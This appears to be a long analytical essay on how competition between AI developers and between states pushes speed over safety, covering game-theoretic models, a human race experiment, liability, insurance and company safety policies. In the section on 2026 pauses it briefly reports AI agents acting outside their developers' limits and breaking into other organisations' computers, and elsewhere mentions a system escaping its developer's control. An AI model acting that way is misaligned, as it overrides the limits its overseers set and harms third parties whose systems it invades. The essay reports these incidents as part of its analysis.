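Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes its AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays its arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, which makes AGI more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

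They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm that achieves AGI can expect to be better off. Above that number, competition makes AGI so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

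As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a working AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to anyone else, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Building AGI is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2. But if the firm stays out and an equally careless rival builds AGI, the firm can expect −6. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0, but it can't bring that about alone. So a firm can choose to race even when it expects a loss and doesn't underestimate the danger.

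This would help explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology that might cause it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may ask for regulation partly out of self-interest, because rules that bind every firm relieve the pressure on each to keep up. That motive is plausible, but a company could also ask for rules because it expected them to hurt its smaller competitors.

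In the model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and they can all end up better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, competitors take advantage of a careful rival. The commitment works only if competitors believe it, though, and a firm can easily announce that it is being cautious while its researchers work as fast as before.

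Extra money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because each firm has enough to spend on safety as well as speed, but in a crowded market they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

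### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

It seems natural to expect that if the possible disaster is terrible enough, competitors will hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster may make no difference. He models two states that can each deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each state, *I* the cost of deploying, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The two roles are worth:

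- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state wants to go first whenever the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Suppose *V* is 40, π is 0.8, *D* is 200 and *I* is 10, and the follower gets nothing. Leading is worth 32 − 40 − 10, or −18, and following is worth −40. The state deploys even though it expects a loss, because following would be worse. If the disaster were twice as bad, leading would be worth −58 and following −80, so leading would still be better by the same 22.

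With these numbers, a state is better off deploying before its rival when *V* exceeds 12.5, but it expects a net gain from deployment only when *V* exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling *D* leaves the lower limit at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 112.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss, without slowing the race.

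Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the horror of nuclear war counts only against striking. In his AGI race, that horror counts equally against striking and waiting.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of disaster. The danger is then the same whether or not the state waits, so it cancels out of the decision. But in his own model the probability of safety rises with research time, so both states would face less danger if both waited. Tan says he is describing a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. Not all races are like that, and his result does not show that the danger is irrelevant to two governments that may still be able to wait together.

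Things get worse if each state trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6. By going first, it expects to prevent a 20-point increase in the risk of a disaster costing 200, a benefit worth 40. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". In this example it exceeds the cost of deploying, so the state would rush to deploy even an AGI with no economic value, just to keep its rival from deploying first. A state that fears disaster more has more reason to hurry. Its rival may reason the same way, though at least one of them must be wrong about being safer.

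In Tan's model, either of two changes would remove the suicide region. If the state that finished second got a large enough share of the prize, about 44% in the example, there would be little point in rushing to be first. Or a regulator could make the leader put up a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. Only the leader would bear that cost, so it doesn't cancel out. But the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. He thinks a smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe deployment.

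### When rivals can see and respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

In the model, each firm sets its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents what safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, disaster can strike, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's advances.

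If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both keep pace with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no danger. So by pacing together, the firms give up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is constant, this gives three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), it costs less than the lost growth, and the firms can't sustain pacing.
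- If the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and so is racing.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but the firms no longer both race regardless of the danger.

The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses the full growth from its own progress, with no slowdown by its rival to offset the loss. Above that limit, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

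With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms are in much the same position as players in the assurance game, and each will race only if it expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with the threshold is then going almost as fast as it can.

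In this model greater danger favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's result, because the leader's restraint makes a difference. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a leader that pauses stops adding to it, and the follower may also prefer to pace by the time it has caught up. In Tan's race, one state's restraint changes nothing because the other deploys anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a developer with a clear lead better, while Tan's is closer to two evenly matched developers, each sure that the other will release tomorrow.

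All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing, but developers have models in their laboratories that outsiders don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, so that a firm's capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when the firm deploys it. Firms keep pacing because each expects the other to start racing if it discovers cheating. A long lag makes cheating more attractive because the cheat can build a large lead before its rival finds out.

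How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. With the same values of α, β and *g* and a discount rate of 3, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 time units at a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. A time unit here is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. A short period of secrecy is therefore enough to prevent cooperation when the hazard is just above the lower limit. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any lag. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so even complete openness doesn't guarantee restraint.

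Knowledge about rivals is dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* because teams choose their safety level once, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much to gamble. It is helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can change speed at any time, so they can use it to respond to cheating. Developers who release new models every few months are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, while a government that thinks it has one chance to win is more like a team in *Racing to the Precipice*.

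### An experiment with human players

The models also differ on which competitors take the most risks. Weak teams do when teams know only their own capability, but closely matched teams do when they know each other's capabilities too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses states that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. These results come from models and don't show how people behave in an actual race.

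For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's moves and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

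The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players shared it. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Each player got 1 point if both moved safely and 2 if both moved unsafely. If only one moved unsafely, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

But unsafe moves also put the player's own winnings at risk, because a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for the player's group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, a player who made three unsafe moves and won had a 30% chance of losing everything.

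Even at 90%, a player could gain by making one unsafe move. Suppose one player moves safely in all nine rounds. If the other does too, they tie and each gets 59 points. If the other makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them, which averages out to about 99 points.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups made unsafe moves about equally often. They also expected a participant's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves. It didn't. (They added the 10% group later, to see whether a bigger difference appeared at low risk.)

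They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants were more likely to move unsafely just after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, among players who were level with their opponent and had just moved safely themselves, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just moved unsafely (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have moved unsafely half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

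The effect of position was weaker. After a round in which both players had moved safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). When the analysis left out the participant's first move, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. It also depended on what the participant had just done. For someone who had just moved unsafely against a safe opponent, the coefficients sum to a slightly positive effect of being ahead on unsafe moves, if anything. The study's title therefore emphasizes falling behind more than the results justify, while there is much better evidence that participants tended to follow an opponent's unsafe move.

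Even that result is tentative, because the researchers found it by exploring the data after their original hypotheses had failed. They also warn that the coefficients describe associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next. Because no participant played without a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the extra points.

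The experiment also differs from the models in who bears the risk. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the models harms everyone. Playing safely protected a participant from the opponent's recklessness, so the experiment lacked the reason for racing in Tan's model and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. People might be more careful if they could ruin a stranger as well as themselves, or less careful if they expected the stranger to ruin them anyway.

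To see which strategies would spread in such a race, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who adopted successful ones. When the maximum risk was 10%, always moving unsafely did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start safely and then copy. If two players using these copying strategies open with the same move, safe or unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race. A high enough private penalty could therefore matter most through its effect on the opening move, although the real participants in the 90% group still often moved unsafely.

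Researchers have also run language models through similar races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that models differ in how they respond to risk, to opponents and to being ahead or behind. Adding more competitors didn't change their behaviour in any consistent direction. A model could recall the rules and still lose track of the state of the race, and changing how the game was presented could alter the model's later play. These models are poor substitutes for human players, let alone for companies.

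### What the models assume

All the models assume that safety slows teams down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this is often true. But the risk of disaster depends heavily on how much safety slows them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the five teams that knew nothing about their capabilities would choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Research that makes testing faster could therefore reduce the danger even if the teams remained just as hostile and eager to win.

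The models also assume that competitors know the payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues' teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard. Nobody knows these numbers for advanced AI, and developers disagree widely about them. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.3 would race, even if its rival believed it was 0.9 and wanted to pace. Since the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead, the more optimistic firm would set the level of risk for both.

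Finally, most of the models have a single finish line. Fudenberg and Koh's race has none, and it is also the one in which selfish competitors can most easily restrain each other. Real AI development has had no finish line so far either. A single finish line also rules out smaller failures. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careless winner either suffers no consequences or causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A company that releases a faulty product usually survives and must then deal with customers, courts and regulators who know about the fault.

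## What restrains companies in civilian markets, and how competition weakens it

When a product injures people, they bear most of the harm, not the company that made it. The company has a financial reason to prevent the harm only if somebody makes it pay. Courts can award damages, regulators can impose fines, customers can leave, insurers can charge more, investors can sell and employees can resign. All of them have some influence over AI developers, but each has weaknesses. Competition from a close rival can also lead a developer to skip a precaution, even when they all work as well as before.

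### Courts and regulators

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. To win a negligence case, they usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A developer that expects to lose such cases has reason to pay for any precaution that costs less than the damages it would save the developer.

Proving that an AI model caused harm can be very hard. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write part of a program that shuts down a hospital's computers. Patients would have to show that the model made a difference, even though the criminal also used other tools and might have managed without it. The developer also holds much of the evidence, such as the record of the criminal's requests and the results of its safety tests.

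A company's ability to pay also limits its liability. If a company worth $4 billion causes $15 billion of harm, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $11 billion. The company therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a $15 billion accident than a $4 billion one.

A regulator can act before an accident happens, and doesn't have to trace an injury to a particular model. It can also hold every developer to the same rule, so that careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, it noted that California, New York and the European Union had started to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. This requirement makes it harder for a developer to drop a precaution quietly, but it doesn't settle how much precaution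 is enough. Regulators also usually know less about a model than its developer does, and their governments may give up rules for fear of falling behind other countries.

### Customers, insurers and investors

Customers restrain a developer when they can see a risk and would suffer from it themselves. A bank that worries about leaked account details will pay more for a model that protects them, and it will leave a developer whose model doesn't. As Askell and colleagues explain, markets reward responsible development less when buyers can't judge how safe a product is, or when the harm falls on other people. Both problems are common with AI. Dangerous behaviour may be too rare for a buyer to notice. The patients in the hospital example never bought anything from the developer, so they can't switch to a competitor, and the criminal, who is a customer, would probably prefer fewer safeguards.

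Bad publicity can hurt a developer even when its customers are unharmed, because it attracts regulators and puts off job candidates. But a serious AI accident would probably damage trust in the whole industry, so the company that caused it would share that damage with more careful competitors.

Insurers can charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, if it skips tests. But they have to estimate the risk to set a price, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to work from. They also prefer accidents that happen independently, so that the premiums of many customers pay for the losses of a few. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci point out in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that banks, hospitals and government agencies may all come to rely on a handful of models, so one fault could hit all of them at once. An insurer that can't afford such losses will exclude them from the policy, and it then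 has little reason to check for the faults that could cause them.

Shareholders lose money when their company loses a lawsuit, but they can't lose more than they invested. Someone who invests $1 million might make $20 million if the company dominates the market, and loses $1 million whether the company causes a $4 billion accident or a $15 billion one. That investor may well prefer the company to risk an accident.

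### Employees

Employees often learn about a fault before any outsider, and a frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets any employee report a suspected violation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. Anthropic also promises in it that its contracts will not prevent former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

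In September 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down if its rivals did too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman's statement followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers. It also followed several security incidents, so it is hard to say how much the resignations and warnings influenced it.

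An employee who resigns gives up a salary and any say in what the company does, and the replacement may object less. Competition gives worried employees another reason to stay. If they think their employer is more careful than its rivals, they may believe that leaving would weaken it and make an accident more likely.

### How a rival changes the decision

An invented example shows how competition can overcome these restraints without weakening any of them. A company has a model ready and is deciding whether to test it for another month. Releasing it a month early adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost $15 billion. Courts, customers and the other groups would together make the company bear 60% of that, or $9 billion, so releasing early adds $90 million to its expected costs.

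A month's delay costs the company $50 million if no rival is near, so it waits. If a rival is close behind, the delay costs $200 million because customers will sign with the rival, so the company releases the model. In both cases, the danger is the same and the company would have to pay for the same share of the harm.

Most of the extra $150 million is business that moves to the rival. The rival's gain offsets the company's loss and the customers still get a model, so that part is not a loss to society. Releasing early, however, adds $150 million to society's expected costs, which is 1% of the full $15 billion. Waiting is therefore probably still better for society when a rival is close, even though it is worse for the company.

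Heavier liability might not be enough to make the company wait. If it had to pay for the whole accident, its expected cost from releasing early would rise to $150 million, less than the $200 million it would lose by waiting. For waiting to be cheaper, a court would have to make it pay more than $20 billion for a $15 billion accident. A rule that made the rival wait too would work better, because the cost of delay would fall back towards $50 million. The company would then wait even if it had to pay for only 40% of the harm.

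The limit on what a company can pay also affects whether it releases early. If the company had only $4 billion to lose, releasing early would add $40 million to its expected costs, so it would release early even with no rival near.

Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses among the misconceptions that make cooperation harder. The managers in this example have no such misconception, because their company really would lose customers to the rival. Correcting people's beliefs wouldn't bring those customers back.

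### When both companies can wait

The company in the example takes its rival's behaviour as given. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each choose when to release, and find that competition can make firms release too early or wait too long.

They start with a single firm. It collects only part of the benefit of its product, because customers usually gain more from it than they pay. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would therefore be too cautious. Let *D* be the harm to society from an unsafe product, *L* the part the firm pays, and *C* the customers' gain for each dollar of the firm's profit. The firm's interests match society's when

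*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

If customers gain 67 cents for each dollar of profit, the right share of the harm for a company to pay for is 60%. A company that pays this share may therefore have the right incentives until a rival appears.

The version with two firms has two periods. A firm can release its model in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second whether to release it. Suppose testing finds every fault, and the two models are so alike that there is an 80% chance that both are safe and a 20% chance that both are dangerous. Supplying the whole market for one period earns 1 if the model is safe and loses 5 if it is dangerous. (The numbers in this example are made up.) Two firms that release together split the gain or loss equally. A firm that finds out its model is dangerous withdraws it.

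Releasing early now loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5), and it reveals nothing that testing wouldn't. But if only one firm releases early and the models are safe, it keeps 80% of the market in the second period. The payoffs over both periods are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.44 |
| Release early | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.30, 0.30 |

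This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms release early and get 0.30, though they would get 0.40 by waiting.

If the first firm to release keeps only 70% of the market, releasing early while the rival waits is worth 0.36, less than the 0.40 from waiting too. Waiting while the rival releases early is worth 0.24, less than the 0.30 from releasing too. Each firm does best by matching its rival, so this is an assurance game. If both still release early, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first firm keeps only 60%, both firms wait. The size of the first-mover advantage can therefore decide whether the firms race and which of the two games they are in.

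Choi and colleagues expect this advantage to be large for AI because users' questions and corrections help improve a model, and because an assistant that knows its user's habits is hard to replace. Many customers still switch easily, however.

The opposite mistake is more likely when testing is poor. Suppose the chance of danger is 25%, testing finds only 70% of dangerous models, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. A firm that releases early alone loses 0.5 on average in the first period and gains 0.45 in the second, so it loses 0.05 overall. If both firms wait, each gains about 0.06. Both therefore wait, although together they would make 0.25 if one released early and only 0.11 if neither did. Each wants the other to release first and find out whether this kind of model is safe.

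For a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when the danger is fairly low and wait too long when it is higher. If the danger is higher still, neither firm would release early even if they acted together. Similar models make a race more likely, because a head start is valuable only if both models turn out to be safe, and that happens more often when the models are alike.

"Too early" and "too long" here are relative to the release timing that would earn the two firms the most together. An even longer wait may be better for society. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do society great harm, it is usually best if neither firm releases in the first period. They suggest setting liability at the right level and then reducing the first-mover advantage. Since governments may have few ways to reduce that advantage, they also see a case for regulating risky releases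 directly.

The model is less useful for understanding catastrophes because it assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an AI system it finds to be dangerous. This may be true of a faulty chatbot, but withdrawal would come too late if people had already copied the system or if it had escaped its developer's control. Letting one firm go first as an experiment would then be a much worse idea.

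### Weaker promises

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

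There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, since refusing to help criminals does less good if they can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. But the clause also ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor. If several developers had similar clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to cut their safeguards to just above that release's level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, and the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that the whole framework "isn't much of a commitment".

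Anthropic went further in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes, the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That commitment was never absolute, since Anthropic could always revise the policy, but it did not depend on what rivals were doing. The new version promises delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

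- Anthropic has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

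Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when competition makes waiting most expensive. Likewise, the company in the invented example would promise to wait when delay costs $50 million but not when it costs $200 million.

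Anthropic gave competition as one reason for changing its promise. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument may be correct, but every developer that considers itself careful can use it, and if all of them do, none will pause. Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed its promise because it expected competitive pressure, not because a pause had already put it behind its competitors.

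Anthropic had other reasons as well. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. American politics had shifted from safety towards competitiveness. And a single company probably couldn't implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which says that the highest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

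The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. But a rival that wants assurance before slowing down can rely less on that freedom than on a promise to pause.

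### Testing at the speed of release

Companies might also respond to competition by testing less. Their own documents contain some evidence of pressure on testing, though not of a decision to cut it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests to keep up. Before release, every model the framework covers goes through these tests, but experts conduct slower investigations only if OpenAI's safety advisers ask for more evidence.

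If an automated test finds in a day the same faults that a team of experts would find in a month, the developer saves time without giving up safety. But some faults can only be found slowly. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models would help someone make a biological weapon. It reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer in that position can wait for the result or release its next model without it, and it has more to lose by waiting if a rival is close.

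### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, however, both companies held back more than their written promises clearly required. AI agents at both had acted outside the limits their developers set, and some had broken into other organisations' computers. In the summer, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. After another incident on 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a policy of pacing releases.

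Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company had also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

These precautions cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that when OpenAI called for common safety standards on 30 November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. InfoCom adds that OpenAI said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers had comparable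 standards. A company that wants rules for its rivals has a motive to stress how acting alone has hurt it, but the claim is plausible.

The summer pause was probably less of a sacrifice than it seems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the computing power moved to other work. Siddiqui reports that by September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company already turning customers away may lose fewer sales by delaying its next model.

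### What the record can prove

The companies weakened their promises in 2025 and early 2026, then acted more cautiously later in 2026. Politics, competition and beliefs about risk all changed over the same period, so we can't conclude that competition caused the first change, or that the second proves competition matters little.

Anthropic might have dropped its pledge even without a close rival, because its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold and because it expected little help from the federal government. OpenAI's clause shows that the company had thought about what it would do under pressure from a careless competitor, but not that it has used the clause. These documents are good evidence that competition affects what developers are willing to promise, but much weaker evidence of how many tests or safeguards it has removed.

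The pauses are just as hard to interpret. Suppose an incident convinces the company in the invented example that releasing early would add 3 percentage points to the chance of an accident, rather than 1. Its expected cost rises from $90 million to $270 million, which is more than the $200 million it would lose by waiting, so it waits even though its rival is as close as before. The expected cost would also be $270 million if the company raised its estimate only to 2 points but expected to bear 90% of the harm because regulators and journalists were now watching it. An outsider who saw only the pause couldn't tell which of these changes had caused it.

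Beliefs about risk do seem to have changed. Altman called the July incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both men made these statements publicly and have reputations to protect, but the pauses came soon after the incidents, as one would expect if the statements were sincere.

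OpenAI also slowed down when a close rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was holding back its Astra model, Anthropic said its own most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence against the claim that competition always overrides restraint. Competition may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how much longer OpenAI would have paused without rivals.

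A better test would compare releases that differed mainly in how close a rival was to launching. If a developer regularly finished testing sooner when a competitor was about to launch, and found more faults after those releases, the case that competition reduces precautions would be much stronger. Researchers would need to know when each round of tests began and ended, what the safety staff asked for, and what the managers knew about the rival's plans, but developers seldom publish any of this.

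## How states intensify the race

A company that loses a race for AI loses money and, at worst, closes, but a government may fear that losing would leave its country at a rival's mercy. Governments can also classify research, fund it with taxes and suspend the rules that make developers careful. They can use similar powers to slow developers down, as the US government did for 18 days in June 2026.

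### The security dilemma

The security dilemma Scharre sees in AI arises because a state that arms only to defend itself can't prove that defence is its only aim, so its neighbours arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits may lose everything. It is also worse when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. For example, a state can use tanks to repel an invasion or to launch one, but it can't invade with a coastal fort.

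Defensive and offensive uses of AI are especially hard to tell apart. A data centre used to design medicines can also be used to look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore look at the same systems and disagree about which country is ahead.

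In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up scientific research with AI. His order directs the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a system called the American Science and Security Platform, and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Less than two months later, the Pentagon announced that it would use the platform too. A Chinese official who reads the order and the announcement has good reason to count the programme as military, even if most of its users do civilian research.

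### What changes when a government joins

When states join the race, the prize grows to include national survival. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, a country gained 3 by accelerating against a careful rival, so a harm of 4 was enough to deter it. If adding survival to the prize doubles the difference between coming first and second, the gain rises to 6, the same harm no longer deters anyone, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

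Enmity is also higher between states. A developer that loses to another in the same country still lives under the same laws and can buy the winner's product. But Katzke and Futerman assume that a state considers being at an adversary's mercy as bad as human extinction, which means an enmity of 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when five teams know nothing about their capabilities and the range of those capabilities (μ) is 2, the risk of disaster is 20% if enmity is 0.5 and 60% if it is 1.

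States can classify their AI projects, which hides both progress and precautions from rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors may fail to keep to a safe pace if cheating takes too long to detect. A state could probably hide cheating in a classified project for longer than a company could. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams sometimes take more care when they can't see each other's capabilities. But a government that classifies its progress will probably classify its safety tests too, making it harder for rivals to trust each other.

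Public money makes companies more willing to race by reducing what they must spend themselves. In Tan's example, where deploying AGI costs 10, deploying before a rival pays off if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If the government covers half the cost, that threshold falls to 6.25. For American companies, though, money may be the least important thing a government can offer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, and private companies already invest hundreds of billions in AI.

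Governments may also relax the rules that make a company pay for harm. The invented company in the previous section waited when it had no close rival, because releasing early would have added $90 million to its expected costs and delay cost only $50 million. If the government halved the share of the harm the company had to pay for, releasing early would add $45 million, less than the cost of delay, and the company would release early even without a rival.

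American politicians and companies have argued for lighter AI rules by pointing to China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the race without it. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would settle the global competition. Both companies would save money under lighter rules, so their warnings are weak evidence of the danger. The argument did not persuade the Senate, which removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

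### American policy

The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. In it, officials proposed cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and selling American AI to allies. They also wanted federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding how much money to give it. They did recommend some precautions, including research on how to understand and control AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

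Export controls on chips slow a rival country down. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. A longer lead leaves room for more precautions, but a country cut off from chips may become more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, doubling both the lead (from 0.2 to 0.4) and the enmity (from 0.5 to 1) leaves the leader's safety level unchanged at 0.4.

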